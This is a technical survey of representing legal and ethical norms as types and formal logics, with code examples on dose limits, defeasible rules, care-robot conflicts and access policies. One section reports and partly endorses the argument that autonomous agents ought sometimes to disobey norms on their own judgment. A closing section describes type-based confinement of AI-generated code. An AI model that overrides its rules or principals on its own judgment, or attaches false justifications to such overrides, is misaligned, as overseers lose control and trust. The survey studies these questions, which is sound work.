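Mally's logic concerned what ought to be the case, whereas Rahman and colleagues stress that prescriptions in this tradition concern what someone ought to do, and that they presuppose a real choice. That already excludes duties such as the one about rain. With "law-abiding" and "law-breaking" as the verdicts, an obligation to do A is a *hypothetical judgement*, meaning one that holds on an assumption, here that somebody has made the choice *x*:

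```
given x : A ∨ ¬A

(∀y : A)    left(y)  = x  →  LawAbiding(y)
    and
(∀z : ¬A)   right(z) = x  →  LawBreaking(z)
```

A value of A ∨ ¬A is either `left` with a performance of A inside or `right` with evidence that A did not happen. Under the rule, if the choice *x* was a performance *y*, then *y* is law-abiding, and if it was an omission *z*, then *z* is law-breaking. Neither half implies that A happens, so when somebody omits the act, the rule still holds and gives a proof of `LawBreaking(z)`. A type theory can therefore represent a broken duty with an ordinary value instead of a contradiction.

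Ross's inference from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post or burn it fails here. Deriving the second duty would require a proof that every way of posting or burning the letter is law-abiding, and the duty to post contains nothing about burning.

Chisholm's story also has a consistent representation. In a natural rendering, Jones has an obligation to go, an obligation to tell that takes evidence of going as its input, and a prohibition on telling that takes evidence of staying at home as its input. Jones stays at home, so his omission is law-breaking and the prohibition on telling applies. The obligation to tell never becomes active because there is no evidence of going.

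The old objection about independence applies again, though. A proof that Jones does not go automatically gives a function from "Jones goes" to anything, so the rule about telling follows from the fact that he does not go.

The formula for simple obligations has a related gap. Suppose a nurse drinks a coffee, and every way of drinking coffee is lawful. The half of the formula about performance is then true. The half about omission is also true, because the nurse did drink the coffee, so there is no omission for it to apply to. If the formula is read as a proposition to prove after the event, it therefore makes drinking coffee obligatory. The account can avoid this by requiring that a legislator lay down the rule before anyone chooses, and that nobody derive rules from what people did, but the formula itself doesn't include that restriction.

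Negation also causes trouble, because in constructive logic a value of ¬A is a procedure that turns any performance of A into a contradiction. This is much stronger than A not having happened yet. An empty outbox on the second day does not refute "the hospital files a report", because the hospital may file that afternoon. Evidence for ¬A becomes available only if A specifies a period, such as "files within 72 hours", and that period is over. Even then, the program has to assume that its log is complete, and this assumption becomes part of the trusted base.

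The account also avoids paradoxes partly by giving up inferences. In standard deontic logic, a duty to record and report a breach implies a duty to report it. Here it doesn't, because the rule applies "law-abiding" only to the two acts together, not to reporting alone. An auditor would probably want that inference. Rahman, Granström and Farjami claim only to analyze deontic notions, which is not yet a logic of norms.

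A programmer can still use the central idea without the full theory, by replacing ¬A with a positive record of what went wrong:

```
data Outcome = Punctual OnTime | Late Receipt

Owed : Outcome -> Type
Owed (Punctual r) = Unit
Owed (Late r)     = Reasons

close : (o : Outcome) -> Owed o -> Closed
```

`Unit` has a single trivial value, so code can close an on-time case without supplying any further information. Code that closes a late case must supply reasons for the delay, or it does not compile. The checker regiments only this contrary-to-duty norm. The program can represent a breach of the 72-hour rule because it treats compliance with the rule as a fact about the data, which may be true or false. Compilation therefore doesn't show whether the hospital reported on time.

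### Norms as formulas

Another option is to keep norms out of the program's types and reason about them separately. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) do this in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* with LogiKEy, a framework for writing deontic logics inside higher-order logic. LogiKEy represents a norm as a function from possible worlds to truth values, and the obligation operator O as a function on such functions. One complete deontic logic takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Higher-order logic has types too, but they only keep the formulas well formed, so a statement that someone has broken a duty is still well typed.

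The tools then perform tasks such as checking whether the norms are consistent, deriving what follows from them, and checking whether a planned action complies. In the architecture Benzmüller and colleagues have in mind, an AI planner suggests actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses them before they happen.

Their case study is an example of Chisholm's structure from European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires that personal data be processed lawfully and that the controller erase any data processed unlawfully. An agreement with a customer adds a duty to keep the data if the processing is lawful. In the example, someone then processes data unlawfully. When this was encoded in standard deontic logic, Isabelle's model finder could not find any situation in which all of these statements are true, and one of its provers derived a contradiction within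 a few milliseconds. The prover also derived an obligation to kill Mary, one of two people named in the file.

The same scenario causes no contradiction in system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist. Its basic notion is the conditional obligation O(*q*/*p*), "*q* is obligatory, given *p*", which is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. The best worlds overall contain lawful processing and stored data, while in the best worlds with unlawful processing, the controller erases the data. These are different sets of worlds, so the duties don't conflict.

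The drawback is that in system E, a plain duty to erase does not follow from "erase, given unlawful processing" and the fact of unlawful processing. The axioms allow that inference only if the condition is settled, meaning true in every world of the model. A hospital that wants an instruction for today therefore has to take it directly from the conditional duty.

LogiKEy stops a program from breaking a norm only if someone builds the ethical reasoner into the system and makes the planner wait for its result. Its advantage is that it can expose a bad set of norms before anyone enforces them. Isabelle reported the contradiction when queried, whereas a type checker accepts the postulates about Jones without a warning. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that proof assistants with richer type systems, such as Lean, Coq and Agda, are in practice even more expressive. In 2019 they still preferred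 Isabelle and the prover Leo-III because those automated more of the proving. It would make sense to test norms in a framework like LogiKEy before translating them into types.

### Violations that the law forgives

Many specifications of software behaviour use temporal logic, which describes what holds always (G) and what holds at some point from now on (F). In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) doubts that temporal logic suits real norms. He argues that an ordinary constraint and its violation contradict each other, but people can break an obligation without making the law inconsistent. They can also compensate for the breach, and the situation may then be legally acceptable, though less than ideal.

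He tests temporal logic on a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian legislation:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before anyone accesses it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The defence excuses its collection of the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so its collection of the medical information is still illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

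In his first attempt to formalise the Act, he writes the ban as G¬A, "at no time does the company collect personal information". A violation is then G¬A together with A, which is a contradiction because G¬A implies ¬A. He therefore adds a compensation operator, which is satisfied if the company never breaks the rule or if it makes amends afterwards.

Under the formula for the medical rule, if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. The company broke the ban on collecting personal information, so the "if" part is false and the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies. The logic therefore classes the company as compliant.

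The cause is similar to the problem with monads and comonads. "Always A" implies A, like `extract` for a comonad, and A implies "A at some point", like `return` for a monad. Governatori uses F, the operator for "at some point", to represent permission, so once the company has collected the data, the formula for "it may collect the data" is true.

Governatori shows only that one intuitive formalisation fails. He allows that temporal logic could represent the scenario if somebody first listed all the lawful histories. But people would then have done the legal reasoning by hand, and checking the histories against norms derived from them would be uninformative. He also says, without working it out, that the paradox is easy to replicate in standard deontic logic, and he conjectures that it affects any logic in which "permitted" means "true in at least one more or less legal state".

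Typestate and session types also describe permitted sequences of steps, so they could inherit the mistake. If a typestate includes the path "collect, then destroy" and both this path and lawful conduct end in the state `Clean`, later code can't tell them apart. Evidence types do better, provided permission comes only from its proper source:

```
permit         : CourtOrder -> MayCollectPersonal
destroyUnread  : Violation -> PersonalData -> Excuse
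collectMedical : MayCollectPersonal -> Patient -> MedicalData
```

The library has no function from `Excuse` to `MayCollectPersonal`, so a company that has made amends still can't use it to collect medical data. The library can represent the illegal collection because `Violation` is a type with values, which presumably come from an audit log.

### Reasons to disobey

An excuse comes after a violation, but sometimes an agent knows in advance that it ought to break a norm. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that an intelligent agent should be able to break the norm in such cases. In one of their examples, a blind person hears that the pedestrian light is green and tells a robot guide dog to go forward. The dog sees a car running the red light and moves the other way.

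They accept hard constraints for software without agency of its own. They object to replacing norms with constraints wherever an activity becomes digital, which is tempting because people are much easier to constrain there. They argue that this can infringe people's rights and make society less safe, and that it hides information, since disobedience may be a sign that a rule is bad.

Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of intentional violation by what the agent says about it and whether it wants witnesses and punishment:

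| Kind | Their example | The institution's response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and audit the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that promote breast cancer checks | Sanction, and log a case for changing the rule |
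| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and ignore as a case for reform |

Their design separates the norms from the policy for enforcing them. A monitor first checks whether the agent broke a norm that applied, and the policy then determines the response. The taxi with the sick passenger is marked "breached, waived" rather than "compliant", and the speed limit stays the same.

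This part would translate well into types. A program could have a separate type for each status, no function that turns a waived breach into compliance, and a waiver function that requires a validated justification. Validation is harder to translate, because Slavkovik and colleagues require the justification to be relevant, fit the agent's own story and not conflict with reliable evidence. A type checker can make generated code attach a reason whenever it overrides a rule, but the code can still attach a false one. Slavkovik and colleagues leave validation to the institution. They have not built or tested the system, and they admit that it implicitly treats the institution as infallible and gives agents no way to contest a decision.

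## Can types handle exceptions and conflicts between norms?

An exceptional act often breaks no norm, unlike a waived breach, which is still a breach. A hospital must not disclose a patient's record, but a doctor does nothing wrong by answering a paramedic who asks about an unconscious patient's allergies. Such norms are defeasible, meaning that further facts or stronger norms can override them. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which people ought to return what they have borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

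Typing doesn't work like this. If a type checker can derive that an expression has some type, it can still derive it after someone adds an assumption:

```
if   Γ ⊢ e : T   then   Γ, x : A ⊢ e : T
```

Here Γ is the list of assumptions so far and `x` is a new name. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Suppose `e` is evidence that nobody may disclose the record. Learning of an emergency cannot remove that evidence. If the emergency also supplies evidence that the doctor may disclose the record, the program can combine the two into a value of `Empty`, from which it can produce a value of any type. Linear types are a partial exception, because adding a linear value that the code doesn't use stops the code from compiling. But this happens regardless of which norm is stronger.

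### The emergency exception, written twice

One solution is to list every exception in the type:

```
data MayDisclose r p = Emergency (InDanger r) (CanHelp p r)

disclose : (r : Record) -> (p : Person) -> MayDisclose r p -> Unit
```

To disclose record `r` to person `p`, code must show that the patient is in danger and that `p` can help. The type contains no unconditional prohibition, so there is nothing to override.

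Suppose the hospital later also has to obey court orders. A programmer adds a second alternative, `CourtOrder (Order r p)`, and existing calls to `disclose` still compile. A function that handles each ground separately, such as one that writes the reason to an audit log, now lacks a branch, and a checker that requires every case to be handled will flag the omission.

An exception to the exception takes more work. If patients may refuse in advance to have their records disclosed even in an emergency, `Emergency` needs a third piece of evidence, `NotRefused r`. All the code that builds an `Emergency` value stops compiling until it supplies this evidence. The evidence must establish that no refusal exists, so the hospital needs a register of refusals that it can treat as complete.

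The alternative is to rank the rules:

```
policy = [refusal, emergency]

decide : List Rule -> Facts -> Verdict
decide []            f = Forbidden
decide (rule : rest) f = case rule f of
                           Just v  -> v
                           Nothing -> decide rest f

disclose : (f : Facts) -> decide policy f = Allowed -> Unit
```

Each rule takes the facts of a case and returns a verdict or nothing. The policy uses the first verdict returned and forbids disclosure if no rule applies. `disclose` takes the facts and a proof that the policy allows disclosure on those facts.

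This version is defeasible because adding a refusal to the facts changes the verdict. Typing remains monotonic. The facts are data inside `f`, so a proof about the old facts stays correct but does not apply to the new ones. The danger is that a program may keep using the old `f`, whose proof is still correct, after a refusal has arrived.

A new exception now requires only one new entry in the list. Code that runs `decide` and branches on the answer compiles without edits, so no error message shows where the program's behaviour has changed. If the law ranks court orders above refusals but the programmer ranks them below, the list is still well typed.

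The constructive account of obligation contains a small example of the listing approach. In a footnote, Rahman and colleagues observe that an omission is punishable only if it is unexcused. Somebody who is travelling during Ramadan, for instance, need not fast. The half of their formula that deals with omissions would then read:

```
(∀z : ¬A)   (¬Excused(z) and right(z) = x)  →  LawBreaking(z)
```

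They leave the condition out because they consider defeasibility part of the dynamics of argument, which they treat elsewhere. Putting it back is awkward because a constructive negation needs a refutation, so nobody could call an omission law-breaking merely because no excuse had come up. Courts often expect the person who relies on an excuse to raise it. A program can follow this practice by checking whether an excuse is on file, but then a late excuse changes the verdict, as in the ranked version.

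### Default rules in Catala

Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, builds the ranking of rules into its syntax. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) illustrate this in *Catala* with section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. People who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. Statutes usually put the general case before the special cases, the reverse of the order functional programmers use. Catala lets programmers keep the statute's order, so each paragraph of code can follow its paragraph of law.

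Internally, a definition becomes a *default term*, ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, which consists of some exceptions, a condition *c* and a value *v*. It works as follows:

- If exactly one exception yields a value, that value is the result.
- If no exception does and *c* is true, the result is *v*.
- If no exception does and *c* is false, the result is empty, and a surrounding default term can supply another.
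- If two or more exceptions yield values, the program stops with a conflict error.

An exception can itself be a default term. The disclosure policy becomes ⟨⟨⟨ | refused :- Forbidden⟩ | emergency :- Allowed⟩ | true :- Forbidden⟩, with the refusal nested inside the emergency rule it overrides. The nesting fixes the priorities before the program runs. Merigoux and colleagues first had the program compare priorities at run time, as in the original logic, but they found this almost impossible to explain, and the American and French statutes they examined did not need it.

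The compiler does not check that exceptions of equal rank exclude each other. If a programmer forgets the keyword `exception` on the $500,000 paragraph, the program compiles but aborts when run on a couple who qualify, because two definitions apply. Types can't catch this, since the conflict error has every type. Merigoux and colleagues proved in the proof assistant F* that the hardest compilation step preserves types and behaviour, which took about 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work. The proof does not prevent the abort, because a correct translation preserves it.

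Suppose the hospital adds a second exception to this policy, for court orders, alongside the one for emergencies. When a court order concerns a patient in danger, both exceptions apply, and under the 2021 rules the program stops even though both would allow disclosure. Stopping is reasonable for a tax return, which a clerk can look at the next day, but in an emergency it has the same effect as refusing to disclose. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for areas of law that leave little to human judgement, and they regard a conflict as a sign of either a programming error or a fatal flaw in the law.

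### Overriding as instance resolution

The Haskell project *Deontic*, which covers more than 35 articles of the Korean Civil Act, has the compiler assemble the chain of rules. It uses *type classes*, Haskell's mechanism for giving a function a different implementation, or instance, for each type. For contracts made by minors, the project declares two layers, `[Proviso, Base]`. The base rule makes such a contract voidable if the minor's guardian didn't consent. The proviso makes it valid if the minor merely acquires a right, as when accepting a gift. The instance for the proviso requires an instance for the layers below it, so the code doesn't compile if that instance is missing. An act with no declared layers is also a type error, so the compiler reports some gaps in the encoded law.

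The result has the type `Judgment [Proviso, Base]`, and an overriding judgment keeps the overridden one inside it so that a lawyer can inspect it. However, the type lists only the layers, not the verdict, and the code in *Defeasible Reasoning* looks up facts such as the guardian's consent at run time. Requiring a function's argument to have this type therefore doesn't guarantee a valid contract, because a judgment of "voidable" has the same type. *Defeasible Reasoning* also classes Catala's priorities as run-time, which is wrong for the static tree that Merigoux and colleagues describe.

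The accompanying *Formal Verification (Agda Sketch)* proves that every judgment yields a verdict and that the operation for combining verdicts obeys some algebraic laws. It states that it does not prove that the encoding is faithful to any formal semantics of norms, that every valid legal argument can be encoded, or that the Haskell compiler resolves instances as intended. The Haskell library documented in *Deontic.Core.Adjudicate* also has a fourth kind of judgment, for counterfactual reasoning, which the Agda version lacks.

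### Proofs that record what would defeat them

Piazza and Sabatini put the exceptions into the proofs. Their calculus uses sequents, which state that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. Each sequent has two control sets, one of formulas that the assumptions must entail and one of formulas that they must not entail. Their example is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is nighttime. "It is nighttime" goes into the second set, so adding it to the assumptions makes the derivation fail its check, and the obligation lapses.

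Ordinary typing lacks this behaviour, and a type checker would have trouble copying it because it would have to establish that something does *not* follow. Piazza and Sabatini build on classical propositional logic, where an algorithm can always decide whether something follows, but in a rich dependent type theory, no algorithm can decide for every type whether it has a value.

Their calculus is also deliberately credulous, meaning that it accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one maximal consistent way of applying the rules (an extension). They argue that a sceptical approach would discard viable obligations too early. If a duty to disclose and a duty of secrecy conflict and neither outranks the other, both count as consequences, each in its own extension. This describes a dilemma fairly, but a program would still need some way to choose, since the calculus would support either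 action.

### Finding conflicts in SLEEC rules

Ranking norms helps only after someone has noticed that two of them conflict. Tools for SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules search for such conflicts. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a care robot for people with mild impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the user assents, and must not call for four minutes otherwise. These rules conflict if the alarm sounds just as the robot finds the user on the floor and the user does not assent.

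The word "unless" needs a precise meaning before any tool can check these rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that earlier formalisations read it as "or", which becomes ambiguous when a rule has two exceptions. If the user refuses, no carer is present and the robot does nothing, the reading "the robot calls, or the user refuses, or a carer is present" is true, but "the robot calls or the user refuses, and the robot calls or a carer is present" is false. The paper replaces "unless" with an if-then-else structure. Calinescu and colleagues likewise let the outermost exception that applies determine the response, so a rule's exceptions form a ranked list.

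*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) distinguishes vacuous conflicts, which arise whenever a rule is triggered, from situational ones. According to *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), a situational conflict requires a history in which no rule has been broken yet, but one will be whatever the system does next. The robot's rules conflict in this way if the user falls at 12:00 and does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must then call by 12:03 but must not call before 12:04.

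Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, because the robot can always wait out the ban and still meet the two-minute deadline. But the user's refusal then counts for only a minute, and the robot may spend part of that minute in a burning home without calling anyone. Giving the smoke alarm priority would avoid the second problem, and the run-time safeguards in the same paper include such a priority.

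The second check is whether the rules stop the robot from doing something it is meant to do. A rule against calling for help without the user's assent fails this check. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help for the people who need it most. The repaired rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to detect responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so this exception requires new perception software as well as a new clause.

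*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for rules that are too strict or too weak, because inconsistent rules make the results of that search unreliable. The people who must resolve the conflicts may not understand the counterexamples in the output, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain them to lawyers, ethicists and others without technical training. Some conflicts reflect competing values, not just drafting mistakes. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message, so avoiding harm conflicts with the user's autonomy and privacy.

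### Conflicting reasons as values

Kvernenes's unfinished draft *Approaches for Normative Conflicts* tries to represent conflicts between norms in Martin-Löf's type theory. It treats an obligation as a "deontic proposition" whose values are reasons for acting. These reasons are of two basic kinds, moral and prudential, and neither reduces to the other. Kvernenes sets `dprop = N₂`, the type with exactly two canonical elements. In the running example, comfort is a prudential reason to drive to work and pollution is a moral reason not to.

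The notation needs repair. If every obligation were literally a copy of N₂, then everything would be obligatory for both kinds of reason, because both elements of N₂ always exist. A version that demands grounds comes closer to the intention:

```
data Ought a = Moral (MoralGround a) | Prudential (PrudentialGround a)
```

Kvernenes calls a conflict *direct* if one reason favours an act and another favours omitting it. A conflict is *indirect* if the reasons favour different acts that a person cannot both perform, such as driving and cycling. An indirect conflict can disappear if the acts turn out to be compatible. Kvernenes reduces both kinds to an inconsistency, but insists that the clash concerns the content of the norms and is not a formal contradiction. A type checker can't distinguish a clash of content from a formal contradiction. The two reasons in a direct conflict are harmless as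 separate values, but a rule such as axiom D, which excludes conflicting duties, would turn them into a value of `Empty`.

There are three ways to respond:

- *Silencing* removes a reason by rejecting an assumption behind it. If the case for driving depends on driving being healthy, and it isn't, the reason lapses.
- *Ranking* compares the reasons by some further standard, such as whether the comfort outweighs the pollution. The new reason contains the result of the comparison, so a reader can see that somebody weighed the two.
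- *Compositional reconstruction* looks for further reasons. The driver may also have a prudential reason to avoid pollution, which moves the conflict into the prudential domain. This does not settle anything by itself, but it may make silencing or ranking possible.

Silencing is consistent with monotonicity. The reason for driving is a function that needs evidence of health benefits, and without that evidence nobody can apply it. If a program has already accepted such evidence and then receives a refutation, it contains a contradiction, and the reason is not withdrawn. Silencing therefore works only where somebody foresaw what might defeat a reason and wrote it into the type, as with the listed exceptions to medical secrecy. For ranking, the theory can record that comfort outweighs pollution but cannot determine whether it does, and Kvernenes acknowledges that a common standard may not always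 exist.

### Type error, empty type or human decision

A type error is the right response when the conflict doesn't depend on the facts of a case. If following a rule always means breaking another, no information that arrives later will help. A checker could also demand a proof that two exceptions of equal rank never apply together:

```
apart : (f : Facts) -> Applies emergency f -> Applies courtOrder f -> Empty
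```

With this requirement, a language like Catala would reject at compile time the programs that now abort when run. Emergencies and court orders can coincide, so nobody can write `apart` for them, and somebody has to rank or combine them. But the error message goes to whoever is writing the code, whether a programmer or an AI model, and they can clear it by ranking the two in either order, even though the choice belongs to the people responsible for the norms.

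An empty type of permitted actions works when doing nothing is safe. If the hospital's norms conflict over a researcher's routine request, a program that cannot construct the evidence keeps the record closed. The care robot has no safe default, because in the fire both calling and not calling break a rule. But a *value* of the type `Empty` is never acceptable, so norms that may conflict should not be written into a program as postulates about what is permitted.

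Where a conflict depends on the facts, the program can represent it and pass it on:

```
data Decision = Clear Verdict | Conflict Reason Reason
```

The checker then requires the code to handle `Conflict`, for example by sending both reasons to a duty officer. Governatori and Rotolo argue in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* that the law sometimes requires an unresolved conflict to spread to other norms and sometimes confines it. A type error blocks the entire program, but a `Conflict` value lets the programmer decide for each function whether the conflict spreads. Billing can go ahead while the disclosure question is open, and a function that forwards the record to an insurer can require `Clear Allowed`.

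A person needs time to answer, though, and the robot has two minutes. Its code must specify what it does in the meantime, and that interim rule already ranks one norm above the other. Calinescu and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such rankings before deployment, and they consider cancelling the project a good outcome if no agreement is possible.

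## Can safety limits, permissions and procedures be written as types?

Many norms at work are simpler than the care robot's. They set a limit, restrict an action to certain people, or fix the order of steps. Types handle these norms best, and each needs a different kind of type.

### A maximum dose

Real dose limits have several parts. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for injected acetaminophen (paracetamol), *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, allows children aged 2 to 12 a single dose of up to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, with a maximum of 750 mg. Doses must be at least four hours apart, and the total in 24 hours must not exceed 75 mg per kilogram or 3,750 mg.

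The single-dose rule fits into a refinement type. The function below takes a weight in whole kilograms, rounded down, and calculates the largest dose that the rule allows:

```
type Kg = int[w | 0 < w]

val dose : w:Kg => int[d | d <= 15 * w && d <= 750]
let dose = (w) => {
  let d = 15 * w;
  if (d <= 750) { d } else { 750 }
};
```

Jhala and Vazou describe how a checker handles such a function. It collects the facts that hold at each point in the code: `w` is positive, `d` equals `15 * w`, and `d` is either at most 750 or above it, depending on the branch. It then adds what must follow from these facts if the result is to have the declared type. This produces a single formula, the verification condition:

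```
for all w.  0 < w  =>
  for all d.  d = 15 * w  =>
    (d <= 750  =>  d <= 15 * w   && d <= 750)  &&
    (d > 750   =>  750 <= 15 * w && 750 <= 750)
```

An SMT solver tests each of the last two lines by searching for numbers that satisfy everything before the final arrow but not what comes after it. The first of these lines has no such counterexample because `d` equals `15 * w`. The last line has none because `15 * w` would have to be both above and below 750. So the formula is valid and the code compiles.

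If the programmer forgets the cap and returns `15 * w`, the formula requires `15 * w <= 750` for every positive `w`. The solver finds the counterexample `w = 51`, which gives 765 mg, and the checker rejects the function. Rounding the dose up to the next 50 mg also fails, because a child of 19 kg would get 300 mg when the limit is 285 mg. A function that always returns 0 passes, because the norm only sets an upper limit.

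The limit per kilogram is a fixed number here. If the program looks it up for each drug, the formula multiplies two unknowns, which Jhala and Vazou's logic does not allow. The programmer can instead write `limit(drug, w)` and leave the function undefined in the logic. The solver can then use only the fact that equal inputs give equal results. This is enough to check that the code compared the dose with the limit, but not that the limit is right. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* recommends solver-backed types for everyday programming, though it says the technology isn't ready yet.

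The single-dose limit and the four-hour gap do not guarantee the daily limit. A child of 20 kg could receive 300 mg every four hours without breaking either rule, which adds up to 1,800 mg a day, but the daily limit is 1,500 mg. The function that gives the drug therefore also needs the total from the last 24 hours:

```
val give : w:Kg => past:int
        => d:int[d | d <= 15 * w && d <= 750
                  && past + d <= 75 * w && past + d <= 3750]
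        => Unit
```

The program reads `w` and `past` from the patient's record as it runs, so their values aren't available to the checker beforehand. The checker accepts a call to `give` only where the code has already made the comparisons, for example inside an `if`. The four-hour gap needs a similar condition on the time.

The FDA label opens with a boxed warning about overdoses, with instructions for staff not to confuse milligrams with millilitres, to dose lighter patients by weight, to program the infusion pump properly and to count acetaminophen from all sources. The type of `give` stops code from ignoring the weight, but it can't detect a badly programmed pump or count doses that nobody recorded.

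The types must also distinguish units. The solution contains 10 mg per millilitre, so 300 mg is 30 mL. If the program sends the bare number 300 to a pump that counts in millilitres, the pump will try to deliver 300 mL, which contains 3,000 mg. That is ten times the limit for a child of 20 kg, although the number 300 satisfies the conditions above. If milligrams and millilitres have separate types, with one function to convert between them, this mistake becomes an ordinary type error.

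A wrong weight is harder to stop. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl who weighed 25 pounds (11.3 kg). A nurse entered her weight as 25 kg, and the emergency department prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day instead of 113 mg. The girl received four of the larger doses before the error was corrected, but suffered no serious harm. Her mother, a medical student, had noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers.

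The nurse typed a number of pounds into a field for kilograms, so separate types for the two units would not have helped. Bokser recommends that software compare each new weight with growth charts, on which the 98th percentile for a girl of that age is 12.9 kg. A refinement type can force the code to make this comparison and handle a failure. The check would have caught the 25 kg entry, but it would miss a smaller error, such as 12 kg for a child who weighs 10 kg. Bokser also cites 479 reports of medication errors that involved patients' weights, of which 322 reached the patient.

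### Permission to watch a film

The type of `give` does not restrict who gives the drug. Fuchs writes such restrictions as dependent types. In Fuchs's approach, the type of an access policy covers the right that somebody wants to exercise, the accessor, the object, and the environment, such as the time of day.

Fuchs's main example is a video service where children under 13 may not watch PG-13 films unless a parent gives permission. If the service kept a list of who may watch what, somebody would have to update it on every child's thirteenth birthday. Fuchs's policy compares the child's age with the film's limit instead. In simplified notation, the central part of the Agda code is:

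```
data HasPermission : User -> Request -> Type where
  granted : (s : User) -> (p : Request) -> (r : User)
         -> isParent s r = True
         -> grantsPermission r s p = True
         -> HasPermission s p

data SafeSender : User -> Type where
  oldEnough : (s : User) -> (p : Request)
           -> ageLimit p <= age s -> SafeSender s
  young     : (s : User) -> (p : Request)
           -> HasPermission s p -> SafeSender s
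```

In this code, `ageLimit p <= age s` is a type that has a value if the user is old enough for the film and is empty otherwise. A ten-year-old who wants to watch a PG-13 film therefore needs the `young` route, which requires a user `r`, evidence that `r` is the child's parent, and evidence that `r` allows this child to watch this film. In Fuchs's test data, two ten-year-olds have the same father, who has given permission to only one of them. The request returns the film for that child and nothing for the other.

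The ages usually arrive at run time, so the function `preCall` makes the comparisons and collects the resulting evidence. It also checks that the request arrives before noon, over a secure connection and at an approved service. If all the evidence exists, `preCall` passes it to `safeCall`, which contacts the server and cannot run without that evidence.

However, the type `SafeSender s` depends on the child but not the film. A ten-year-old is old enough for a cartoon with no age limit, so code can build the evidence from the cartoon and pass it to `safeCall` with a request for the PG-13 film. Fuchs's `preCall` doesn't do this, because it uses the same request throughout. But the policy is supposed to hold for any code that compiles, including code written by a careless programmer or an AI model. Changing the type to `SafeSender s p` and making `safeCall` take the same `p` as its request prevents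 the swap.

### The comparison with Rego

Fuchs compares Agda with Rego, an open-source policy language, using the introductory example from Rego's documentation. The example has two rules: no server may offer telnet, and no server reachable from the internet may offer plain http. A program that uses Rego describes the server in a data format such as JSON, sends the description with a query, and receives an answer. The program then has to act on the answer, but no compiler checks that it does.

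In Agda, a function can require a server paired with a proof that the server is acceptable. One server in the example offers telnet, and code that tries to prove it acceptable does not compile. Agda can check this at compile time only if the server's description is in the source code. If the program loads the description later, the check has to happen at run time, as it does in Rego. Even then, code can't pass the server to such a function unless the check succeeds.

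Fuchs also points out that Rego depends on its caller to collect all the relevant facts first, and these may be out of date by the time Rego evaluates the policy. An Agda program can fetch facts during the evaluation, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Another advantage is what Fuchs calls a regression proof. The example sorts protocols into bad, weak and strong ones, and the code includes a proof that no protocol belongs to two categories. If somebody later adds a protocol to two lists, the program stops compiling. However, the paper lists http as both weak and strong, which such a proof should reject.

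Fuchs argues from worked examples and does not measure how many policy errors each language prevents or how long people take to write the policies. The case for Agda is convincing where skipping a check would have serious consequences, but weaker for a team that would have to learn dependent types to write two rules about servers.

### Facts from outside

No proof in the source code can establish how old a child is. Agda's keyword `postulate` deals with this by declaring a name and its type without a definition. A postulate about ages might look like this:

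```
postulate
  ageOf : (u : User) -> AgeClaim registry u
```

The checker then accepts `ageOf u` as the registry's claim about the age of `u`, wherever the code uses it. Fuchs values postulates because they separate proofs from assumptions. A reviewer can search for the keyword and read the list of assumptions.

Fuchs suggests using signed claims to reduce what the service must assume. `oldEnough` would then need evidence that the service trusts a certain claim server and that this server has made a claim about the user's age. The service would have to assume only that the claims of certain servers are right, rather than every user record. No postulate can ensure that those claims are true.

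Generated code must not be able to produce such evidence itself. In Fuchs's sketch, the constructor for an age claim accepts any server, any user and any number, so code that can call it can claim that a ten-year-old is 40. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, prevent this by hiding constructors. In their system, an AI model writes Haskell code, which runs only if it type-checks. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves entries accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and the agent's code can obtain these only from the function that fetches entries from DBLP.

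File access works the same way. The function that reads a file takes a capability of type `Path`, so a call with the text "/etc/passwd" does not compile. Code can derive a `Path` for a file from the `Path` for its directory, and a run-time check rejects any result outside that directory. Because Haskell has functions that bypass its types, the agent has to write in Safe Haskell, a subset of the language that excludes them.

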